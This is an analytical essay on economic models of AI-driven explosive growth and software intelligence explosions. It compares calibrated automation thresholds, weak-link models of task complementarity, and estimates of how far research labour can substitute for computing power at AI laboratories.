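| Software research | Software efficiency | f_S × r_S |
| Hardware research | Computing power per dollar | f_H × r_H |
| Research for the rest of the economy | Productivity, then output, which pays for more chips | f_A × r_A/(1 − α) |

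The research rows follow from the definition of r. If AI performs a share f_S of the tasks in software research, 1 percent more AI labour raises research effort by f_S percent, which eventually raises software efficiency by r_S times f_S percent.

In the production of goods and services, α is again the elasticity of output with respect to capital, which here means ordinary capital such as machines and buildings. The elasticity with respect to labour is 1 − α. An extra 1 percent of AI labour directly raises output by (1 − α) × f_Y percent. Reinvestment in ordinary capital multiplies this by 1/(1 − α), so output and spending on chips both rise by f_Y percent. General research raises productivity by f_A × r_A percent, and reinvestment multiplies the resulting gain in output by the same factor.

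All four loops start and end with AI labour, so their effects can simply be added. The eigenvalue test becomes

f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_A r_A/(1 − α) > 1

Forethought's criterion, r_S > 1, is the special case in which AI performs all software research and nothing else, so f_S is 1 and the other shares are zero. If AI performs all the work of producing goods and services but no research, the sum is exactly 1. Doubling the number of AI workers and machines then doubles the number they can build in a given time, so growth is exponential at a constant rate.

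### What the addition assumes

In this model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 1, so 1 percent more AI labour always raises a sector's labour input by f percent, whether there are a thousand AI workers per person or only one. If σ were below 1 and the automated share stayed the same, each additional 1 percent would raise labour input by less and less as AI labour grew. Davidson and colleagues find that AI can still cause an explosion in that case if it takes over new tasks fast enough.

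The shares f are also constant, so the formula describes an economy in which AI reaches a certain level of automation and stays there. Investment and each sector receive constant fractions of the available resources. As in Trammell and Korinek's economy with two stocks, these fractions affect how fast everything changes but do not appear in the test. Real companies would adjust them, for example by moving AI workers into hardware research if it turned out to be much more profitable than software research.

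If σ = 1 and employers pay for each kind of labour according to what it adds, f is AI's share of a sector's total labour costs. A laboratory may let AI write most of its code and still have a low f, if most of its labour spending goes on the judgement of its human researchers. Tasks that looms and tractors took over long ago do not count towards f. In the interpretation that Jones takes from the economist Joseph Zeira, that earlier automation is part of α.

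### Thirteen percent

The calibration sets r_S at about 1, r_H at 5, r_A at 0.32 and labour's share of income, 1 − α, at 0.6. If AI performs the same share f of the tasks in every sector, the sum is

f × (1 + 1 + 5 + 0.32/0.6) = 7.53 × f

The sum exceeds 1 when f is above 13 percent. With automation only in software and hardware research, the threshold is 17 percent, and with automation only in hardware research it is 20 percent. Fully automating software research alone brings the sum to exactly 1, so any automation elsewhere then leads to explosive growth.

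In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for a wider audience, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues acknowledge that 13 percent may seem surprisingly low. They calculate that 8 percent automation would already double the steady growth rate of output. At 8 percent the sum is about 0.6, so an outside push that sends 1 percent more labour into the loops brings a further 0.6 percent, then 0.36 percent and so on, for a total of 2.5 percent. At 12 percent the sum is 0.9 and the same push adds up to about 10 percent. Growth rises somewhat less than these totals because the push comes from growth in the human workforce, which does a smaller share of the tasks as AI does more.

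Hardware dominates the calculation, accounting for 5 of the 7.53. The formula gives the automation of a task in hardware research five times the effect of automating one in goods and services, and about nine times the effect of automating one in general research. (The column puts the advantage over final goods at about ten, which is closer to the second ratio.)

The figure of 5 is the semiconductor estimate mentioned earlier. It rests on a single case study, covering 1971 to 2014, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which gives chips a β of 0.2. No other technology in the paper has a β nearly as low, except cotton on one of two measures, where research became more productive instead of less. Corn has a β of 4.5 or 7.2, depending on the measure, and soybeans 3.8 or 6.3. If hardware had the same r as the whole economy, 0.32, the threshold for uniform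 automation would be 35 percent instead of 13.

The other inputs have little effect on the threshold. The calibration uses the later value of β for the whole economy, 3.1. Replacing it with 3.4, from the working-paper version of that study, changes the threshold by less than 0.1 percentage points. Lowering labour's share of income from 0.6 to 0.5 changes it by about 0.2 percentage points.

### Changing the returns

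There are good reasons to doubt that r_H would be 5 in a takeoff. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accepts that computing power per dollar has historically doubled about 5 times for each doubling of all research inputs. It expects fewer doublings when only the thinking part of research grows, because chip research also needs equipment and physical experiments. Chips are also getting closer to physical limits. Forethought gives the chip-technology loop only about a 65 percent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself after full automation, whereas an r_H of 5 would put that loop at five times the threshold and make sustained acceleration certain.

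The next table shows the thresholds with r_H halved and with two other values for software, both well within the range of published estimates.

| Returns | Every sector equally | Software and hardware research only | Hardware research only | Software research only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r_S = 1, r_H = 5 | 13% | 17% | 20% | full automation gives exactly 1 |
| r_S = 0.8, r_H = 5 | 14% | 17% | 20% | never |
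| r_S = 1.5, r_H = 5 | 12% | 15% | 20% | 67% |
| r_S = 1, r_H = 2.5 | 20% | 29% | 40% | full automation gives exactly 1 |
| r_S = 0.8, r_H = 2.5 | 21% | 30% | 40% | never |

The value of r_S, which has received most of the attention in the debate about software explosions, barely affects the threshold for uniform automation. Nearly doubling r_S from 0.8 to 1.5 lowers the threshold from 14 to 12 percent, while halving r_H raises it from 13 to 20 percent. If only software research is automated, r_S determines whether the sum can exceed 1. But even with r_S at 0.8, if software research is fully automated and r_H is 5, automating just over 3 percent of the tasks in the other three sectors is enough to bring the sum above 1.

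The model also allows for a fixed factor, an input such as land that no one can produce more of. Suppose it earns 10 percent of income in goods production, labour still earns 60 percent and ordinary capital earns the remaining 30. The weight on f_Y falls from 1 to 0.6/0.7 = 0.86, and the weight on f_A from 0.53 to 0.46. The threshold for uniform automation rises only from 13.3 to 13.7 percent, because most of the sum comes from research on software and hardware. But if an economy automated all goods production and no research, its sum would fall from exactly 1 to 0.86, so its growth would slow down instead of staying exponential.

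A fixed factor in hardware research would reduce the sum far more. If half of the effort in that sector depended on laboratories and equipment that could not grow, its contribution would be halved, as in the rows with r_H at 2.5. Whether the threshold is low therefore depends mostly on how much chip research AI workers can do without more of the other inputs.

### A larger sum can mean a later explosion

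Davidson and colleagues also simulate when their model economy would reach a singularity. With 20 percent of tasks automated in every sector, the sum is 1.51 and growth becomes infinite in roughly nine years. With software research fully automated and 5 percent of tasks automated elsewhere, growth becomes infinite sooner, in roughly six years, even though the sum is lower, at 1.33.

The sum measures how much of a gain comes back after a trip through the loops, and leaves out how long the trip takes. Software is improving much faster than hardware or the rest of the economy, so a scenario that relies on software starts with a great deal of momentum. The effect already shows up in the law of motion for a single technology that supplies its own researchers. If it begins at a continuous growth rate g, it reaches infinity after

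1/(g × (λ − β)) years

If λ is 1, β is 1/r. A technology with an r of 1.51 that starts at 30 percent a year, roughly the pace of chips, then takes about ten years. One with an r of 1.33 that starts at 110 percent a year, roughly the pace of AI software, takes less than four. A fast start can therefore make up for weaker feedback, though these are not the simulated dates, because the full model has several technologies advancing at once.

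The returns also affect which scenario has the larger sum:

| Returns | 20% automation everywhere | Full automation of software research, 5% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| r_S = 1, r_H = 5 | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| r_S = 0.8, r_H = 5 | 1.47 | 1.13 |
| r_S = 1.5, r_H = 5 | 1.61 | 1.83 |
| r_S = 1, r_H = 2.5 | 1.01 | 1.20 |
| r_S = 0.8, r_H = 2.5 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Halving r_H brings uniform automation almost down to the threshold. The economy still passes the test, but Davidson and colleagues warn that output may take many decades to diverge when feedback is only slightly above the threshold. The formula for a single technology gives a rough idea of the delay. If r is 1.007, the unrounded sum in that row, and growth starts at 30 percent a year, the singularity is about 500 years away. In the last row, full software automation passes by less than 0.002, far less than the uncertainty about any of the returns.

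Davidson and colleagues describe the six-year result as an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calibration, and it leaves out bottlenecks they consider important. It also depends on assumed starting growth rates, which do not appear in the explosion condition. If every rate in the model started a third higher, each timeline would be three quarters as long, so nine years would become less than seven and six years would become four and a half.

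The model's starting rate for hardware is 37 percent a year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page last updated in November 2026, the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. The assumed rate is just inside that interval. But Epoch AI found growth of only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, followed by roughly a doubling each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A modeller who took the starting rate from only one of those periods would get a very different date from the same sum.

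The loops also run at different speeds for physical reasons. Forethought estimates that training a new leading AI system takes about three months. A better chip design takes many months to manufacture, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Even a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years, by Epoch AI's estimate. In the innovation-network model, output turns into working chips without any such delay. This makes little difference while the economy doubles every decade or two, but doublings get ever faster as a singularity approaches, and six years would allow only about three rounds of data-centre construction. Delays of this length most affect the loops through hardware and output, and therefore the uniform scenario, which already has the later date.

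Like the law of motion, the sum does not account for limits to growth. Forethought guesses that, on top of the gains in software, chip technology could improve by about 6 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits, and chip production could grow by about 5 orders of magnitude using energy available on Earth. If those guesses are right, an explosion could multiply computing power many times over before reaching these limits. If chips had room for only one more tenfold improvement, hardware would soon stop contributing to the loops, but an estimate of r_H from past growth would still be 5.

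## Jones and Tonetti's weak links and tasks that only humans can do

The innovation-network model can add up its loops because it sets σ at 1. Many economists think σ is well below 1. If they are right, tasks are complements, and improving one helps little unless the others keep up. If a laboratory's AI writes code ten thousand times as fast, but its managers still take a week to choose the next experiment, most of the extra code goes unused. On this view, the tasks that only people can do limit the whole process, and no value of r leads to a singularity until machines can do every task.

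### The limit short of full automation

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones worked out what complementary tasks imply for AI. They treat AI as the latest stage of an automation process at least 200 years old. They build on the economist William Baumol's observation that industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slower industries take up more of it.

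Suppose that machines do a share f of the tasks, people do the rest, and each group spreads its work evenly. With machine labour N, human labour H and a σ of 0.5, effective labour is

1 / [f²/N + (1 − f)²/H]

Effective labour stays below H/(1 − f)², however large N becomes. Machines that do half of the tasks can at most quadruple what the people would achieve alone. The limit is 100 times at 90 percent automation and 10,000 times at 99 percent. For other values of σ below 1, the exponent is 1/(1 − σ) instead of 2, so at σ = 0.3 the limit for 90 percent automation is 27 times.

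If research effort has this form, r is no longer the test. AI can't push effort past the limit, and once effort stops rising, growth keeps falling. A high r only means that technology gets further before it slows down. The argument assumes that better technology makes people hardly any better at the tasks they still do.

Automation can raise growth permanently even if it never finishes. If machines are plentiful and take over 2 percent of the remaining tasks every year, a constant number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. At σ = 0.5, effective research effort grows by 4 percent a year. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, technology growth stays at about 1.3 percent a year as f approaches 100 percent, without an explosion.

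Full automation removes the limit, but the result depends on what machines take over. If machines do all the work of producing goods, and technology keeps advancing, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. If machines do all the research while people produce the goods, Aghion and colleagues get a true singularity provided that β is below 1, so full automation of research is not sufficient by itself.

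Even a superintelligence may also be unable to improve some essential inputs much. Computers have become about 10¹¹ times as fast since the Second World War, while power plants have improved modestly and face thermodynamic limits. If physical tasks are essential, output could stay finite even with unlimited intelligence, unless that intelligence also made physical tasks radically more productive. Aghion and colleagues consider this possible but not assured.

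### What machines took over after 1950

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti try to measure how much weak links have mattered. They warn that the numbers in their March 2026 draft may change.

In their model, either a worker or a machine can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. A firm switches a task to a machine when the two cost the same, so it gains nothing from the switch itself. It gains afterwards, because the machine keeps improving while the worker would hardly have improved.

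To estimate how many tasks had switched, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks in each sector and to judge how far machines had taken over each one at intervals of about a decade. They call this measurement "heroic". By this measure, the machines' share in US private business was 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. This share includes earlier automation, such as the work taken over by combine harvesters and spreadsheets, which f in the innovation-network model leaves out. On average, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

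Together with official data on output, labour and capital, these answers imply that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. Jones and Tonetti then imagine that firms stopped handing tasks over to machines in 1950, while machines kept improving at the same pace. The economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth (the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain) up to 2023, because the better machines would still have been doing only the same third of the tasks.

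These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If machines took over tasks at half the reported rate, the minimum gap between machines and people drops from 3.6 points to 0.1. The results also depend on σ, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. At 0.1, the lost growth is 57 percent of actual growth, and at 0.5 it is 134 percent. The estimates also changed between drafts. In January, Jones and Tonetti estimated that machines improved at least 5 points faster than people and general productivity combined. A seminar summary from February, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes around half of past growth to automation.

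The evidence that σ is below 1 is stronger. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. With a σ above 1, cheaper computing would normally have increased that share. Several studies of how easily capital replaces labour also estimate σ at 0.3 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the σ between individual tasks must be lower still, because those estimates include the effect of switching tasks from people to machines. But all of this evidence is about whole industries or the whole economy, and tasks inside an AI laboratory may be easier or harder to substitute.

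### Infinite software and a slow explosion

Suppose that AI makes the tasks behind a share s of the economy infinitely productive and nothing else changes. Jones and Tonetti show that output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of the economy. Infinite software would therefore raise output by 2 percent at σ = 0.5 and by 0.9 percent at σ = 0.3. Infinite cognitive labour, which has a share of one third, would raise output by about 19 percent at σ = 0.3.

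Jones has since published an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the journal's managing editor, reports that the article also gives a 19 percent gain from replacing all cognitive labour, but there the labour makes up half of the economy's inputs. For a share of one half, the formula gives 19 percent if σ is 0.2 and 35 percent if σ is 0.3.

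The formula keeps the output of all other tasks constant, so the displaced cognitive workers add nothing to it. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and were as productive there as the people already doing them, the gain at σ = 0.3 would rise from 19 to about 48 percent. Investment and better research would add more. The small percentages are therefore a first-round effect and a poor guide to what an economy with fully automated cognitive work would eventually produce.

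Jones and Tonetti's full model includes some of these later rounds. Firms spend part of their output on research, the resulting ideas improve machines a great deal and people a little, and better machines take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti run a slow version, in which machines keep improving as they did in private business after 1950, and a fast version, in which machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they did in the computer industry.

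| | Slow version | Fast version |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' improvement, relative to people's | 3.6 points a year faster | 9.5 points a year faster |
| Economic growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Infinite income | after 2100, and only if machines can do every task | before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks |

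In the slow version, people in 2060 are 13 percent richer than they would be if growth had stayed constant. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes a similar forecast from an earlier draft, with output 4 percent higher by 2040. He attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to weak links.

Each version has three possible endings: machines eventually do every task, people keep 3 percent of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the slow version, the first ending leads to infinite income and the second to growth well below today's. Yet the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so knowing whether the economy will eventually explode would not help predict growth in 2050.

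The fast version has since become faster. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains. But Jones's slides from May 2026 show growth in the fast version rising to 13 percent a year. The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), whose writer heard Jones speak, dates that figure to 2040 and gives σ as 0.2.

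### From a share to an elasticity

In the innovation-network sum, the automated share f serves as the weight of each loop. The weight is really the elasticity of effective labour with respect to AI labour, which always equals f at σ = 1. At σ = 0.5, with N now standing for AI labour, the formula for effective labour gives

elasticity = (f²/N) / [f²/N + (1 − f)²/H]

When half of the tasks are automated and there are equal amounts of AI and human labour, the elasticity is 0.5, the same as the share of tasks automated. If AI labour then grows a hundredfold but AI still does only half of the tasks, the elasticity falls to about 0.01. The extra AI labour goes to tasks that already have more than enough of it, so effective labour only doubles.

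This drop can reverse the test's result. If every sector has an elasticity of 0.5, the calibrated sum is 7.53 × 0.5, or about 3.8, far above the threshold of 1. With an elasticity of 0.01, the sum is about 0.075. An economy may therefore pass the test easily at the start of a takeoff but fail it after AI labour has grown for a few years, even though the returns to research and the automated share have stayed the same.

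The elasticity recovers if AI takes over more tasks. To keep it at 0.5 after a hundredfold rise in AI labour, the automated share must reach about 91 percent. Effective labour would then rise about thirtyfold instead of doubling. The table shows how the required share grows.

| AI labour per unit of human labour | Elasticity if AI stays at half of the tasks, σ = 0.5 | Automated share that keeps the elasticity at 0.5, σ = 0.5 | The same, σ = 0.3 |
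|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 76% | 83% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 91% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 99% | 99.8% |

### Whether automation can keep up

Davidson and colleagues answer the objection by showing that their threshold still holds with σ below 1 if AI takes over tasks fast enough to keep the elasticity from falling. In this example, the ratio of automated to human tasks must grow in proportion to (N/H)^(1−σ). At σ = 0.5, that ratio has to double whenever AI labour quadruples.

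The condition is stricter than it needs to be. If the elasticity falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the calibrated sum is still 1.5. The condition is also consistent with the result of Aghion and colleagues. As AI labour approaches infinity, the required share approaches 100 percent, so in such an explosion the last human task disappears just as growth becomes infinite.

How demanding the condition is depends on how fast AI labour grows. If it doubles every ten months, like the number of virtual researchers that Nvidia's chips could run, starting level with human labour and with half of the tasks automated, the automated share has to reach 89 percent after five years and 98.5 percent after ten. The ratio of automated to human tasks would be growing by about 52 percent a year. By ChatGPT's count, that ratio grew by about 3 percent a year in private business between 1950 and 2023. A repeat of the past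 would fall far short, but nobody has measured the rate for AI research in a comparable way. (Tadepalli infers the speed of automation from the length of the tasks that AI can complete.)

The two speeds are not independent, though. Cheaper AI labour gives firms a reason to hand over more tasks, and Jones and Tonetti build this into their model. Where the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, machines' share of total income stays at about 36 percent. In a competitive economy, that share equals the elasticity of output with respect to machines, so automation in this case keeps up almost exactly. Jones and Tonetti can then write down a simple criterion of their own. Growth explodes if Φ (phi) exceeds 1, where

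Φ = r × [gain to people + s/(1 − s) × gain to machines]

Here r is 1/3 and s is machines' share of income. The gains are the percentages by which people and machines get better at their tasks when ideas increase by 1 percent. People gain 0.5 percent in both versions, while machines gain 4.13 percent in the slow version and 9.96 percent in the fast one. The factor s/(1 − s) includes the feedback that occurs when higher output leads to more investment in machines.

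Φ is 0.95 in the slow version and 2.06 in the fast one, so only the fast version exceeds the threshold of 1. But with population growth of 1 percent a year, a Φ of 0.95 implies long-run economic growth of 19 percent a year, which the economy approaches so slowly that growth has reached only 2.5 percent by 2075. Even with a Φ of 2.06, twice the threshold, the explosion is about 40 years away. Jones and Tonetti also give a shortcut for estimating Φ from data. With this shortcut, raising the automation rate from 1.7 to 1.8 percent a year moves the slow version from just below 1 to just above. A difference of a tenth of a percentage point in ChatGPT's answers therefore determines whether growth explodes, but it would hardly change the forecast for the next few decades.

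A simple criterion can thus hold when σ is below 1, as long as automation is fast enough, but it fails if machines never take over certain tasks. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through a confused night or running a kindergarten classroom. If such tasks are essential and always need people, the elasticity eventually falls towards zero, however fast automation was until then.

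Growth can still be large before the tasks that only humans can do limit it. Suppose that people keep 5 percent of the tasks in every sector and that AI quickly takes over the rest. With σ = 0.5 and the calibrated returns, the sum stays above 1 until there is about 2,400 times as much AI labour as human labour. Effective labour is then about 350 times what people could supply alone. With σ = 0.3, the sum falls below 1 once AI labour is about 150 times human labour, when effective labour is about 70 times the human level. In both cases the theorem rules out a singularity, but even a seventyfold increase in effective labour in every sector, including research, would be a bigger change than anything in Jones and Tonetti's slow version before 2060.

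The Bayesian Investor post disputes the speed of automation, not the algebra. It predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040 because it expects general-purpose robots to match typical human workers around the end of this decade. It argues that σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human. But if energy became the scarce input, a low σ would still tie output to energy. That limit would be looser, since people can build power plants much faster than they can raise and train workers. The post is more convincing when it objects that the data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI that learns many kinds of task. Jones and Tonetti's fast version doesn't make up for the missing data, since it extends the history of one industry to the whole economy.

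Jones and Tonetti's model cannot represent an AI company that automates all of its research while people still do most of the work in hospitals and schools. The model produces ideas from the same final goods that people consume and invest, so research automates at exactly the same pace as everything else. Aghion and colleagues allow for this case by separating cognitive from physical tasks, and in their model intelligence can explode while output rises only modestly. Jones and Tonetti's forecasts of slow economic growth are therefore compatible with a fast software explosion. Forethought's test, r > 1, assumes that AI does all AI research, so no human weak links remain in the software loop. With the number of chips fixed, however, computing power for experiments could become the scarce input.

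## Computing power for experiments and two opposite conclusions from one data set

If AI systems did all the research at an AI company while its stock of chips stayed the same, millions of AI researchers could be waiting for the same machines. How much this would hold back a software intelligence explosion depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research labour and computing power. Whitfill and Wu made a first estimate of σ for AI companies. They got 2.58 with one version of their model and −0.10 with another, using the same data set.

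They start from Jones's law of motion, with a research effort that combines labour and computing power for experiments. With the number of chips fixed, the condition for explosive growth depends on σ:

| σ | Condition for a software intelligence explosion |
|---|---|
| above 1 | r > 1 |
| exactly 1 | r × labour's weight in research effort > 1 |
| below 1 | β is negative |

The condition for σ = 1 is the correction that put all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below the threshold. If σ is below 1, research effort can't rise past a limit, so growth keeps accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But then a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

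### What the laboratories bought

When computing power becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants the most research for its money raises its computing power per employee by σ percent. Whitfill and Wu could therefore estimate σ from how much computing power and labor AI companies bought and the prices they paid, without measuring research progress.

Whitfill and Wu have 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Staff numbers come from the business database PitchBook, and computing prices from rental rates for the chips each company probably used. Wages come partly from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI, and partly from job postings, salary websites and news reports. The figures for research computing power are the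 weakest. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on computing power for research as for training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year.

The total-compute version of the model has two inputs, labour and computing power. The frontier-experiment version replaces computing power with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest training runs. As training runs grow, each of these experiments needs more computing power.

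The versions can give different values of σ for the same purchases. Suppose that computing power becomes half as expensive relative to wages, and a company buys six times as much of it per employee. Since 2^2.58 = 6, σ is 2.58. Now suppose that the company's training runs also grew sixfold. A frontier-sized experiment then costs three times as much relative to wages as before. The company still runs the same number per employee despite the higher cost, so σ is zero.

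The actual estimates look much the same. The table gives them with their standard errors in brackets, along with the checks Whitfill and Wu ran.

| Data or method | σ, total compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| Only 2020 and later | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
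| Local wages used to correct for other influences | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but all the negative estimates are within two standard errors of zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Whitfill and Wu call the results of their checks qualitatively similar. However, the estimate of 0.89 in the last row is below 1, so in that case even the total-compute version rules out an explosion unless β is negative. The estimate from 2020 onwards is less than one standard error above 1. The total-compute version therefore does not reliably show that labour can replace computing power.

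The frontier-experiment version has a different problem. If research computing power is always a third of training computing power, every company can always run the same number of frontier-sized experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The assumption also puts training computing power on both sides of their equation, which helps explain why it fits the data almost perfectly. But they also give a reason to take this version seriously. Adding the size of training runs to the equation lowered the estimate from 2.58 to about zero, which should not have happened if only total computing power mattered.

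Jones and Tonetti inferred a σ below 1 for the whole economy partly because computers' share of income fell as computing got cheaper. At the AI companies, spending shifted from wages towards computing power as computing got cheaper, so the total-compute version gives a σ above 1. Evidence from the wider economy may therefore be a poor guide to AI research.

### The ceiling

With equal weights and computing power fixed at 1, the standard formula for two inputs becomes

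research effort = [½ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where L is research labour relative to its starting level and ρ is 1 − 1/σ. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so research effort approaches a ceiling of (1/2)^(1/ρ).

| ρ | σ | Effort with 2 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |
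| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The ceiling is extremely sensitive to σ when σ is close to 1. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of 0.89 implies a ceiling of about 330. The ceiling falls to 14 if σ is one standard error lower and rises to about 10^75, which is no ceiling in practice, if σ is one standard error higher.

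The ceilings also depend on the weight given to computing power. If that weight is two thirds instead of one half, the ceilings of 1,024, 32 and 5.7 fall to 58, 7.6 and 2.8. According to Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research computing power and $700 million on salaries in 2024, so computing power made up 59 percent of the combined spending. A more careful calculation raises that share to about 75 percent.

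These are limits on research effort. If λ is 1, a thirty-twofold rise in effort makes progress thirty-two times as fast. If λ is 0.6, the same rise makes progress only eight times as fast.

### How soon the limit would matter

Epoch AI used this kind of calculation to argue against a software explosion. It cited a study of US manufacturing that estimated σ between labour and capital at 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.4, and argued that an explosion would then die out before software became ten times as efficient. Tom Davidson responds in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that computing power would probably not become a serious bottleneck until late in an explosion.

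Davidson says he doesn't know how Epoch AI arrived at less than a factor of ten. The criterion for acceleration may explain it. Progress accelerates only while r times the elasticity of research effort with respect to labour exceeds 1. With equal weights, that elasticity starts at 0.5 and falls as AI researchers multiply. If r is 3, the product starts at 1.5 and, with ρ at −0.4, falls to 1 once software is 5.7 times as efficient. With ρ at −0.2, it falls to 1 after a 32-fold efficiency gain, when research effort has risen only 4.2-fold, far below its 32-fold ceiling.

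Limited computing power can affect whether progress accelerates well before it does much to limit the speed of progress. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, full automation immediately gives a company 900 times the labour. With equal weights on labour and computing power and a ρ of −0.2, research effort would jump about tenfold, but progress would then slow down unless r was above 4.9. With a ρ of zero, an r above 2 would be enough to prevent the slowdown. Davidson is right that even the lower end of his range allows a large speed-up, but at that end the speed-up would probably not sustain itself.

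This calculation depends on Davidson's range for ρ, and he has several reasons for rejecting the lower values found in studies of other industries. Those studies typically compare situations in which the ratio of labour to capital differs by about a factor of two. As the table shows, that difference is too small to distinguish a ceiling of 5.7 from no ceiling. Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. These are good reasons to distrust a ρ of −0.4, but the true value for AI research remains unknown.

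Existing estimates of σ also come from changes in the number of workers, whereas a takeoff would bring smarter and faster workers. In a survey of eight AI researchers cited by Davidson, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. With a ρ of −0.4, equal weights and a λ of 1, even unlimited labour could not speed up progress that much. The survey and the manufacturing estimate can't both be right, but eight guesses are weak evidence against a measurement.

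Davidson also argues that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments, research effort doubles whatever σ is, and the condition for an explosion is again r > 1. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly criticizes the debate about ρ because the formula for the ceiling describes how inputs combine at one moment and leaves out how accumulated ideas make the same chips more productive later. However, if the compute needed per experiment fell more slowly than the compute needed per AI researcher, a σ below 1 would limit progress to the slower gain.

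The argument also fails if useful experiments have to be as large as frontier training runs. Better algorithms improve the experiments and the frontier models equally, so the number of frontier-sized experiments stays the same, as Whitfill and Wu point out. The assumption that changes their estimate of σ from 2.58 to zero therefore also determines whether software progress can relieve the shortage.

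Davidson doubts that experiments need to be near frontier scale. Over the past ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so the number of near-frontier experiments that supply could support fell considerably. If such experiments were essential, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed. Whitfill and Wu's data can't be used to test this argument, because Whitfill and Wu assume that each company's number of near-frontier experiments is constant. The historical evidence for Davidson's view is also weaker than it looks, because total computing power grew throughout the period and some of the measured progress came from algorithms that help only at large scale.

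Researchers' experience supports both conclusions. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and that further research might improve these methods. They conclude that the available data cannot settle the question.

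### Choosing better experiments

Even if each experiment needs the same computing power, AI researchers could learn more by choosing experiments well and stopping unpromising ones early. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this ability by giving AI models eight research tasks, such as selecting training data. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on one Nvidia H100 chip. At least two human experts tried each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt served as the standard.

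The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts did, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. For the leading models, this multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The multiplier acts on the scarce input, though it is not an estimate of σ. If it applied to all of a company's research, multiplying effective computing power by 2.3 would raise the ceiling from 5.7 to 13 at a ρ of −0.4. Choosing experiments better still would raise the ceiling again without new chips, which supports Davidson's case.

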